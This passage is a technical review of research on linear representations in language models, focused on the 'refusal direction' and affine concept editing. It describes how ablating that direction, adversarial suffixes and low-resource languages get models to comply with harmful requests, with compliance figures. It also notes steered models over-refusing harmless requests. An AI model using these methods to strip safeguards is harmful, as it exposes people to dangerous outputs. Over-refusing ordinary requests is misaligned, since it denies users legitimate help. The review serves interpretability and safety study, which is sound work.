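Language models' representations of numbers have a more elaborate structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, plus the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first quantity varies along a line, and each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position because they end in the same digit. Together, the line and the circles form a generalised helix.

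To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the helix's reconstruction of another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the other number's real activation and 6.1 for a reconstruction from the nine directions along which the activations vary most. The helix did worse than the nine-direction reconstruction on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it may not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

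The helix is not one-dimensional either. Whether it is a linear representation depends, as in Othello, on the choice of feature. The activation is well approximated by a linear function of nine quantities computed from the number, though it is not a linear function of the number itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark count their result as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, and they are right if that form requires features to be one-dimensional.

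The one case that lacks both properties comes from a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a single vector forward. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same space and marked its position by magnitude, which the researchers call an onion representation.

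Similarly, the number 352 encodes three digits at different scales, and no weighted sum can extract the 5, because one has to subtract the 300 first. Any direction in the onion representation also crosses several layers at once.

In the smallest networks, whose vectors had 48 numbers, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never produced the right sequence. Onion edits, which scaled a symbol's vector according to its position, worked 83% of the time. With 1,024 numbers, the linear edits worked every time. Networks with large enough vectors therefore seem to learn linear codes for this task, though onion edits still worked 94% of the time in the largest networks. Modern chat models have even larger activation vectors, but those vectors also have to represent far more information.

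### Why the middle layers?

The mathematical case for linear representations applies only to the last layer, but experiments often find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. According to Lee and colleagues, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. The middle layers are also best for political leaning. They consider the mismatch between the mathematics and the experiments an open problem.

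Some of the evidence shows no peak in the middle layers. Linear information about place and time levels off about halfway through the network. In OthelloGPT, probe accuracy for "mine" and "yours" was 99.0% in the middle and 99.5% at the end. Lee and colleagues note that non-linear representations appear most often at the last layer, but one of their examples is the number helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted throughout the network, starting near the input.

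Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different features. The theory is about the choice between two next words, such as "king" and "queen". Most experiments look for properties of the text, such as whether a review is positive, which a model might compute in its middle layers and then use to choose a word. Gupta and colleagues expect a similar division, with early and middle layers representing the day and late layers representing the output. When they steered around the weekday ring, the model's output changed in steps at layer 2 and more smoothly at layer 28.

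This would explain why the last layer is not the best place to look for sentiment, but not why the middle layers represent it linearly.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

Even a direction that works well on short prompts may not represent the same concept later in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day prompts included.

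The new probe still flipped in longer conversations, including one in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god, and another about whether the model is conscious. Answers to general science questions kept roughly their original scores, but the scores for true and false answers reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. When the model played both parties in an argument about its own consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with each change of role. The effect was much weaker for science fiction stories, and for conversations with the smallest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters.

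A changing offset can't explain these flips. Lampinen and colleagues measured

margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

and summed it over the questions. Adding the same vector to both activations would leave the margin unchanged, so for it to change sign the two answers must move differently along the direction. There was also some sign of a common shift, because in the conversation about consciousness all the answers moved somewhat towards the false side. A new reference point could correct that shift but not the reversal.

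The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the answer should be yes. Steering along it made the model say yes more often when there was no earlier conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but less often after the conversation about chakras. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish what causes the reversals. They suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, which need not change what it "believes".

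### From facts about the input to a disposition

Whether a square holds a black disc is a fact about the input that anyone can check from the list of moves. Refusal, however, is something the model tends to do when it receives certain requests. Two models can represent the same request as equally harmful and still differ in whether they refuse it. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may therefore measure a property of the request rather than the model's tendency to refuse it.

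Linear probes succeed on truth and sentiment, which makes a refusal direction plausible but doesn't establish that one exists. The frequency results are also hard to apply to refusal. Merullo and colleagues counted how often pairs of names appeared together, and there is no obvious equivalent for refusal, which developers train into models largely through later fine-tuning.

The counterexamples are also limited as evidence about refusal. Days form a cycle and numbers have repeating digits, but refusal has no comparable structure that would suggest a circle or a helix. Representing refusal could still require several directions.

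The findings about context are more worrying because jailbreaks often work by giving the model a role to play, and Lampinen and colleagues saw directions reverse in that kind of conversation. If context also shifts the representation of refusal, as it shifts the weekday ring, a reference point computed from short, harmless requests will be wrong for other kinds of prompt, even if the direction is right.

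## The finding that one direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that produce it. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 preview of their paper, they report finding only the circuit's rough outlines and learning little from them. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request activate the same intermediate feature and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them.

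The paper tested both predictions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters: four Qwen models, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama 2 and two Llama 3. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote that he had not expected the paper to be a big deal because he regarded it as standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions.

### Choosing the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The harmful requests came from four safety-testing datasets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as describing two benefits of going to college. Unlike the prompt pairs used in contrastive activation addition, the two sets were not matched in topic or wording, so the difference in means could reflect other differences between them besides harmfulness.

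They took the activations at the chat-format tokens between the request and the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gives one difference in means, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five such positions, has 160 candidates.

To compare the candidates quickly, they looked only at the first token of the reply. Gemma's refusals generally begin with "I", as in "I cannot". If P is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal, the refusal score is

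log [P / (1 − P)]

which is zero when P is 50% and positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They then took three measurements for each candidate, using a further 32 requests of each kind:

- the average refusal score on harmful requests with the direction ablated;
- the average refusal score on harmless requests with the vector added, which had to be above zero;
- the change that ablation made to the model's predictions on harmless requests, which had to stay below a fixed limit.

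They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the word "I". They then picked the remaining candidate with the lowest score on the first measurement. The selected directions came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through the network.

The interventions worked better in some models than in others. In Gemma 2B, ablating the direction lowered the refusal score on harmful requests to −14.4, and adding it raised the score on harmless ones to 6.7. In Llama 3 70B, adding the direction brought the score on harmless requests to only 0.13, equivalent to a refusal probability of about 53%.

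A candidate direction passes the limit on changes to harmless requests only if the model behaves almost normally on those requests when the component along that direction is zero. This favours directions along which harmless activations already lie near zero, or along which the model tolerates being moved there. Good results with the chosen directions are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem for using the zero vector as the offset in general.

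### Removing it

In the main test, Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token while the model answered 100 new harmful requests. They checked the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a separate model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. The two measures can disagree. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one ablated model explained that the Earth is round, without refusing or complying. Without ablation, the models refused nearly all the requests. Ablation lowered the refusal rates and led to unsafe answers.

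They also used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with, as judged by a classifier. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the developer places before the conversation.

| Model | No ablation | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
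| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The wording of the default system prompts doesn't explain the difference between the two families. Llama 2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, but Qwen 7B and 14B still complied with 75.5% and 78.0% of the requests when given Llama 2's prompt. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general. Across 12 system prompts, ablated Llama 2 7B complied with an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. For ablated Qwen 7B, the average was 76.7% and the standard deviation was 5.9 points.

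The Llama 2 results limit the claim that refusal depends on this one direction. Ablation keeps the component along the direction at zero regardless of the system prompt, so any remaining refusals must have another cause. Some of the failures to comply may have been weak answers rather than refusals, but this is unlikely to explain the 58-point gap in the largest model.

### The effect on general ability

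Ablation would be a poor test of refusal if it damaged the model in general, because a model that can't follow a conversation can't refuse properly either. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran the models on standard benchmarks before and after ablation. The table shows the scores for the largest model in each family. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions.

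| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fall consistently. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics a model might refuse to discuss, so the drop may be a side effect of the change in refusal.

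Ablation also disrupted the models' predictions of text less than activation addition methods that suppress refusal by subtracting the vector. This is some evidence for using zero as the reference point. In units of r, subtraction moves every activation by 1, whereas ablation moves it by its own score, s. If ablation does less damage, ordinary text probably has scores fairly close to zero along these directions. The offset could then be small, at least for directions that had already met the limit on changes in responses to harmless requests.

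### Adding it

The second test used 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues added r, at its original length, to the activations at every token, but only in the layer that r came from. Models that normally answered such requests now refused them. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They did not find this result surprising. In earlier work, adding a "harmfulness" direction to another model, Vicuna 13B, had raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points. The new parts were mostly the removal test and the finding that the same direction worked for both addition and removal.

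### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing the requests tested, which supports the claim that it is necessary. The claim that it is sufficient is supported by the fact that adding it caused refusals even when nothing in the request called for one.

Neither result shows that a model has only one refusal mechanism. Other directions might be just as necessary for refusal, and other vectors might be just as good at causing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The harmful requests in the 2024 study would not have revealed these.

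The preview offered another argument for a single dimension, based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first of these directions was enough to separate harmful from harmless requests, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. But activations from two very different sets of requests will often vary most along the line between the sets, whether or not the model uses that line to decide when to refuse. Principal component analysis also normally begins by subtracting the average activation, so it can't show whether the line passes through zero.

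What the direction represents is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or might not match any concept people would recognise. Gemma's excuse about yoga would fit a direction for danger. They could not distinguish these possibilities with their data, because they compared harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, with harmless ones, which the models nearly always answered. Later work by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

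Whatever the direction represents, it seems to be involved when a prompt alone, rather than an edit to the activations, stops a model from refusing. Adversarial suffixes are strings of apparently meaningless text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix on 128 requests in Qwen 1.8B. It greatly reduced the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect.

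They traced part of the effect to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. With the adversarial suffix added, these heads attended less to the request and more to the suffix. This evidence complements the two interventions, though it comes from one small model and one suffix. By contrast, earlier work found that adversarial suffixes left a "harmfulness" direction largely unchanged. This difference is another reason to think models may represent harm and refusal separately.

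### A fixed value and a relative shift

Ablation sets the score to a fixed value (s' = 0), whereas addition shifts it by a fixed amount (s' = s + 1), so the two tests are not opposites. The opposite of addition would subtract 1, which in the earlier two-coordinate example would take the harmful mean from 2.2 to the harmless mean's 1.2, not to 0. Ablation also acts on every layer, while addition acts on only one. Yao and colleagues were criticising this same pair of operations when they complained that the study used one estimate as two kinds of mathematical object.

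The success of ablation doesn't show that a score of zero means "no refusal". Suppose that a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.7. Setting the score to 0 would stop all refusals, but so would setting it to 0.5 or 1.2. An experiment that tries only zero doesn't show which of these values, if any, is the normal level for a request that the model has no reason to refuse. Addition doesn't show this either, because it shifts the score by a fixed amount whatever the normal level is.

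The preview had used a different version of the second test, which also set a fixed value. Its authors measured the average component along the direction on harmful requests and gave every harmless activation that same component:

s' = s(m₊)

Here m₊ is the harmful mean. In the example, a harmless activation with a score of 1.5 would move to 2.2, whereas addition would move it to 2.5. The final score no longer depends on the starting score, and the target comes from the model's own behaviour. The matching choice for removal would have been the average score on harmless requests, but both the preview and the paper used zero.

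### Newer chat models and other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They translated the requests from English into 13 other languages and checked whether a direction found in one language also worked in the others.

A refusal direction computed from requests in one language usually worked in others. Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance with harmful requests in every language tested, and ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests raised it to around 90% or more in nearly all cases. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English vector reduced compliance to 0% in most languages.

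Yoruba was the main exception. Even without intervention, the three models Wang and colleagues compared complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English vector reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but the harmful and harmless activations were less clearly separated outside English. Wang and colleagues argue that this weaker separation makes it easy to get round refusals by switching language. Parallel directions don't imply a shared reference point, because the harmless averages of two languages could still lie at different positions along a shared direction.

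Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5 14B to check whether Yoruba was a special case. The results in Belarusian were much like those in English. Without intervention, the model complied with 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian. Ablating the English direction raised this to 99%, while adding the English vector lowered it to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model complied with 88% and 92% of harmful requests without intervention, and adding the English vector reduced these figures to 41% and 43%.

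Ablating directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik mostly failed to raise compliance. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, close to the normal 5%, and lowered it in Bashkir from 88% to 72%. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in English to 33% but made no difference in Tajik. Ivanova also found that the model's activations barely separated harmful from harmless requests in these languages.

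This is to be expected because, although a difference in means always produces a vector, that vector can capture refusal only if the model treats the two groups differently.

### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes the first word of its reply. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, so it may decide later. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four reasoning models. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly trained to consider safety policies as it reasons.

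To test whether the reasoning affects the decision, they generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. Answers varied much less when the chain was held fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.045 to 0.003. In a smaller model based on Llama, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine the decision. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98.

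Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed refusal directions by contrasting requests the model consistently refused with requests it consistently complied with, all from the same collections of harmful and borderline requests. This is a better contrast than the 2024 study used because the direction is less likely to simply represent harm, although the refused requests may still have been more harmful on average. They computed one version of the direction from activations at the end of the prompt and the other from activations during the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of responses to 487 held-out requests that counted as refusals.

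| Model | No ablation | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The effect was weaker on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. On these requests, the average compliance score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 depending on the model and the direction. In Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, it was only 0.50 to 0.60 for both directions. The two directions also had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

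Ablation did more damage than it had in the earlier chat models. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms. Removing the prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B raised the share of unfinished chains of thought from 2.4% to 39.9% on the 24 requests, because the model sometimes got stuck in loops or wrote gibberish. The harder tests, which require much longer answers, may explain some of the difference from the 2024 results.

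Yamaguchi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that the refusal direction partly overlaps with general abilities. An offset could also cause similar losses. If the normal level along the direction isn't zero, ablation disturbs the activation at every token of a long chain of thought, and small errors can build up. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because they only set the component to zero.

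## The affine account of refusal, derived step by step

Marshall and colleagues showed that directional ablation and activation addition each use only some terms of a longer formula. Both leave out the term for the reference point's position along the direction.

### Splitting an activation around a reference point

To split an activation v in the affine way, first subtract a reference point v₀. Then split the remainder into a part parallel to r and a part p perpendicular to it:

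v = v₀ + p + s₀(v) r

The number s₀(v) is the distance from v₀ to v along the direction, counted in copies of r. To find it, take the dot product of both sides with r. The term with p drops out because p is perpendicular to r:

r · v = r · v₀ + s₀(v) ‖r‖²

Dividing by ‖r‖² and rearranging gives

s₀(v) = (r · v) / ‖r‖² − (r · v₀) / ‖r‖²

The first term is a weighted sum of the coordinates of v, and the second does not depend on v. So s₀ is an affine function of v with the constant term −(r · v₀)/‖r‖², which is the negative of the offset. If v₀ is the zero vector, the constant term is zero and the affine account reduces to the linear one.

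This algebra works for any activation and any v₀, so it can't show by itself that refusal is affine. Its use is to make the choice of v₀ explicit. Once someone has made that choice, steering means keeping v₀ and p and replacing s₀(v) with a chosen value a:

v' = v₀ + p + a r

Since p is what remains of v − v₀ after removing its projection onto r, the same formula can be written as

v' = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(v₀) + a r

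### Choosing the reference point and the unit

The formula does not yet determine the position of v₀ along the direction or the length of r. Marshall and colleagues fix both by requiring a = 0 and a = 1 to correspond to known levels of the behaviour. At a = 0, the steered activations should have the same component along r as m₋, the mean activation without refusal. At a = 1, they should have the same component along r as m₊, the mean activation with refusal.

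After steering, every activation has the component proj_r(v₀) + a r. The two requirements are therefore

proj_r(v₀) = proj_r(m₋)

proj_r(v₀) + r = proj_r(m₊)

The first allows v₀ = m₋. Subtracting it from the second gives r = proj_r(m₊ − m₋). The direction of r is already that of m₊ − m₋, so the projection changes nothing and r = m₊ − m₋. The difference in means is thus the only length that puts the two means exactly one unit apart. Substituting both choices gives affine concept editing (ACE):

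v' = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(m₋) + a r

An equivalent form is

v' = v + (a − s₀(v)) r

ACE is therefore activation addition with a separate strength for each activation, namely whatever is needed to bring its score to a.

A value of a = 0 means as much refusal as in the average request the model answers. That need not be no refusal at all, just as 0 °C is not absolute zero. Marshall and colleagues require only that v₀ represent "some standardized degree of behaviour". The scale also depends on which requests are used to compute the two means, so different harmless requests could give a different zero.

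### Which terms the older methods keep

The affine scores show what each method leaves out:

| Method | Steered activation | Affine score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | v + a r | s₀(v) + a |
| Directional ablation | v − proj_r(v) | −s(m₋) |
| Ablation, then addition | v − proj_r(v) + a r | a − s(m₋) |
| ACE | v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(m₋) + a r | a |

Activation addition keeps the last term and drops the two projections, so the final score depends on the initial one. Ablation keeps only the first projection, so the final score is the same for every activation, but its value depends on where the zero vector lies. Adding a r after ablation makes the score adjustable but does not correct this error.

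The preview of the 2024 refusal study had in effect already used ACE with a = 1 to induce refusal, but it had not used ACE with a = 0 to remove refusal.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, describe the missing term as a baseline. Harmless requests may carry some of the information along r, and ablation removes that too. They also note that researchers normally apply ablation at every layer and ACE at only one, so a comparison of the two methods in their usual forms varies the number of layers as well as the reference point.

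### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the mean without refusal is (4, 1) and the mean with refusal is (6, 1). Then r = (2, 0) and ‖r‖² = 4. The two means score 8/4 = 2 and 12/4 = 3 when measured from the zero vector, so the offset is 2. They score 0 and 1 when measured from the mean without refusal.

The activation (5.8, 3) lies near the refusing level, and (4.2, 0) lies near the non-refusing level. The table shows where each method sends them, along with affine scores.

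| Method | First activation | Score | Second activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (5.8, 3) | 0.9 | (4.2, 0) | 0.1 |
| Subtracting r | (3.8, 3) | −0.1 | (2.2, 0) | −0.9 |
| Directional ablation | (0, 3) | −2 | (0, 0) | −2 |
| ACE, a = 0 | (4, 3) | 0 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| ACE, a = 1 | (6, 3) | 1 | (6, 0) | 1 |

Subtracting r brings the first activation close to the normal level for a request the model answers, but pushes the second almost a full unit below that level, so the two remain 0.8 apart. Ablation removes this spread but puts both activations at a score of −2, which is two full gaps from the non-refusing mean, on the side away from refusal. A model might simply comply there, or it might behave strangely, since neither group of requests has an average near that level. ACE removes the spread and puts both activations at a level the model normally reaches.

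No method in the table changes the second coordinate. Anything the model represents there about the request survives the edit.

### When the offset matters

Suppose instead that the means are (0.2, 1) and (2.2, 1). The direction is still (2, 0), but the offset has fallen from 2 to 0.1. Ablation now leaves every activation with an affine score of −0.1, which is almost the same as ACE with a = 0, so an experimenter could hardly tell the two methods apart.

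In general, ablation sets the affine score to minus the offset:

s₀(v') = −(r · m₋) / ‖r‖²

When the offset is small, the method for removing refusal is nearly the same under the linear and affine accounts. The two can be distinguished in practice only when the offset is large. The selection rule in the 2024 experiments tended to favour small offsets, so the success of ablation there is compatible with both accounts.

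The offset can also be written as

offset = (‖m₋‖ / ‖r‖) × cos(m₋, r)

Marshall and colleagues doubted the zero vector partly because typical activations lie far from it. By this formula, however, the offset is zero whenever the non-refusing mean, m₋, is perpendicular to r, no matter how far m₋ is from zero. But a small cosine between them can still produce a sizeable offset if m₋ is much longer than r. If m₋ were 20 times as long, a cosine of about 0.016, which is typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, would give an offset of about 0.3.

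In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) measured the overlap between the refusal direction and the mean harmless direction at the last layer of eight chat models. The absolute cosine ranged from 0.02 in Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.47 in Gemma 2 9B. It was below 0.13 in all four Qwen models and above 0.3 in all four Llama and Gemma models. The size of the problem therefore seems to vary a lot between models at that layer, but researchers usually apply ACE near the middle of the network, where the overlaps may be different.

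The sign of the offset also matters. In Llama 3.2 3B, Dang and Ngo found that last-layer activations had an average cosine with the refusal direction of −0.28 on harmless requests and 0.32 on harmful ones, so a score of zero lies between the two groups. If activations in both groups have similar lengths, the offset is about −0.47, and ablation leaves an affine score of about 0.47. Ablation then moves a harmful request only about halfway to the harmless level and a harmless request about halfway towards refusal. The worked example has the opposite problem, since its large positive offset makes ablation go too far. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation was too strong in a recurrent network, where it led to nonsense.

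### Shifting every activation

We can test whether a method depends on the position of the zero vector by adding the same vector t to every activation, recomputing the means, applying the method, and then subtracting t from the result. If the outcome is the same as without the shift, the method commutes with the shift and does not depend on the position of zero.

The shift leaves r unchanged and turns the non-refusing mean into m₋ + t. For activation addition,

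(v + t) + a r = (v + a r) + t

so it passes the test. Ablation gives

(v + t) − proj_r(v + t) = (v − proj_r(v)) + t − proj_r(t)

The last term is an error that is zero only if t is perpendicular to r. ACE produces the same −proj_r(t), but its reference point adds +proj_r(t), which cancels it, so ACE passes.

Moving the means from (4, 1) to (0.2, 1) and from (6, 1) to (2.2, 1) was such a shift, with t = (−3.8, 0). It takes the activation (5.8, 3) to (2, 3). Ablation then gives (0, 3), and undoing the shift gives (3.8, 3), whereas ablation without the shift gave (0, 3). ACE with a = 0 takes the shifted activation to (0.2, 3), and undoing the shift gives (4, 3), the same result as without the shift.

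Cosines between activations and a direction also depend on the choice of origin. In the original coordinates, the cosine with r is 0.89 for (5.8, 3) and 1 for (4.2, 0), so the second activation looks more aligned with refusal even though its score is much lower. Measured from the non-refusing mean, the cosines are 0.67 and 0.20. Yao and colleagues observe that subtracting the mean first makes cosines independent of shifts.

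### Does normalisation give the zero vector a role?

Passing the shift test is an advantage only if the position of zero makes no difference to the model either. Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a model should still hold after any change of coordinates that the weights can absorb without changing what the model computes. So if the weights could absorb any shift, a score measured from zero would describe the coordinates rather than the model.

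In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) considered two models that give identical output scores for every input. They proved that, under mild conditions, if the final map from activations to scores has no constant term, a linear map relates the two models' final activations, so zero in one corresponds to zero in the other. If the final map has a constant term, the activations can also differ by a shift, because a change in the constants can compensate for it.

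Most current chat models normalise the activation before that step and before each attention or feed-forward component. The models in Dang and Ngo's study use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the division as moving each activation along the line through it and zero until it reaches a sphere centred at zero, so the activations (4, 1) and (8, 2) end up at the same point.

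A shift changes which activations lie on the same line through zero, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that RMSNorm isn't invariant to re-centring. Rotations don't cause this problem because they leave lengths unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) relies on this to rotate a model's residual stream without changing its output. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it ignores a shift that adds the same number to every coordinate. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out one direction, so the position of zero still matters in general under LayerNorm.

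The claim that the zero vector is arbitrary is therefore wrong for these models if taken literally. Their normalisation layers measure length from zero, so ordinary changes to the weights could not compensate for shifting every activation.

However, the linear account of refusal also requires zero to be the level at which refusal is absent, and this does not follow from zero being the centre of the model's geometry. On the sphere, an activation scores zero when it is at right angles to r, and normalisation does not make this the typical score for harmless requests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average for harmless requests was on one side of zero and the average for harmful requests was on the other.

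Normalisation gives a reason to worry about ablation when the offset is large. Removing a large component along r shortens the activation, so normalisation then makes the remaining components larger than they would otherwise be. In the worked example, ablation produces (0, 3) and ACE with a = 0 produces (4, 3). The second coordinate is 3 in both, but after RMSNorm, leaving aside the learned factors, it is 1.41 with ablation and 0.85 with ACE. The next component therefore receives a value two-thirds larger under ablation.

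The objection is also a problem for ACE, because the activations (4, 1) and (8, 2) are identical after normalisation but have affine scores of 0 and 2. A fixed offset makes sense only if activations have similar lengths. If they don't, a reference angle might be better than a reference point.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found evidence that the angles of activations carry most of the information. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test refusal. Probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. Lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma, so a fixed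 offset looks riskier in Gemma.

Length still affected the quality of the output. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly towards a concept and then made the activation 20% longer without changing its angle, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the concept scores hardly changed. They suggest that steering strongly at a fixed length leaves less room for other information.

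Some methods keep zero as the centre and correct for the harmless level in another way, or not at all. Dang and Ngo remove the component of r along the mean harmless activation, then ablate along the remaining direction. The harmless mean then scores zero without an offset. This correction reduces the separation between the two groups, though at least 88% of it remains with the overlaps they measured. In the worked example, where r is almost parallel to the harmless mean, only 24% would remain. Unlike ACE, this correction fails the shift test, because the direction from zero to the harmless mean changes with t. *Angular Steering* (2025) also keeps zero as the centre, and treats both activation addition and ablation as rotations about it within a plane.

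### Standardised steering

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardised if its parameter a determines how much of the behaviour the model shows, whatever the prompt. They also require that the model show the behaviour at a = 1 and not show it at a = 0. For refusal, a standardised method should make the model decline to give career advice at a = 1 and comply even with a request for a botnet at a = 0.

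Activation addition isn't standardised in this sense. At a = 0 it changes nothing, so the model still answers the question about careers and refuses the one about botnets. Ablation comes closer because it gives every activation the same score, but the offset fixes that score at a single level. ACE can set the score to any level, and 0 and 1 correspond to known averages.

The derivation guarantees standardised scores at the layer where ACE acts, but not standardised behaviour. Marshall and colleagues edit the activations of all tokens at that layer, so that no information along r can bypass the edit. But the parts perpendicular to r still differ between prompts, and later layers might use them to detect that a request is harmful. Behaviour would be standardised only if those layers took their information about refusal mainly from r. This has to be tested by experiment, and in practice ACE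 came closer to standardised behaviour than activation addition did, without fully reaching it.

Marshall and colleagues recommend standardisation for total control over a behaviour, but say that other methods may be preferable for merely biasing a model towards one. Correcting over-refusal is a good example. Suppose a model refuses whenever the affine score exceeds 0.5. A career question scores 0.1, a harmless question about killing a computer process scores 0.6, and a botnet request scores 0.9. Subtracting 0.2 r lowers the scores to −0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the model now answers the process question and still refuses the botnet request. ACE would give all three requests the same score, so the model would either answer them all or refuse them all.

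Behaviours that come in degrees raise a similar problem. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested Angular Steering, which turns every activation to the same angle. The paper reports that this works for yes-or-no behaviours such as refusal but is too crude for the range between sycophancy and honesty. Angular Steering differs from ACE in measuring angles from zero, but both discard the differences between inputs along the direction.

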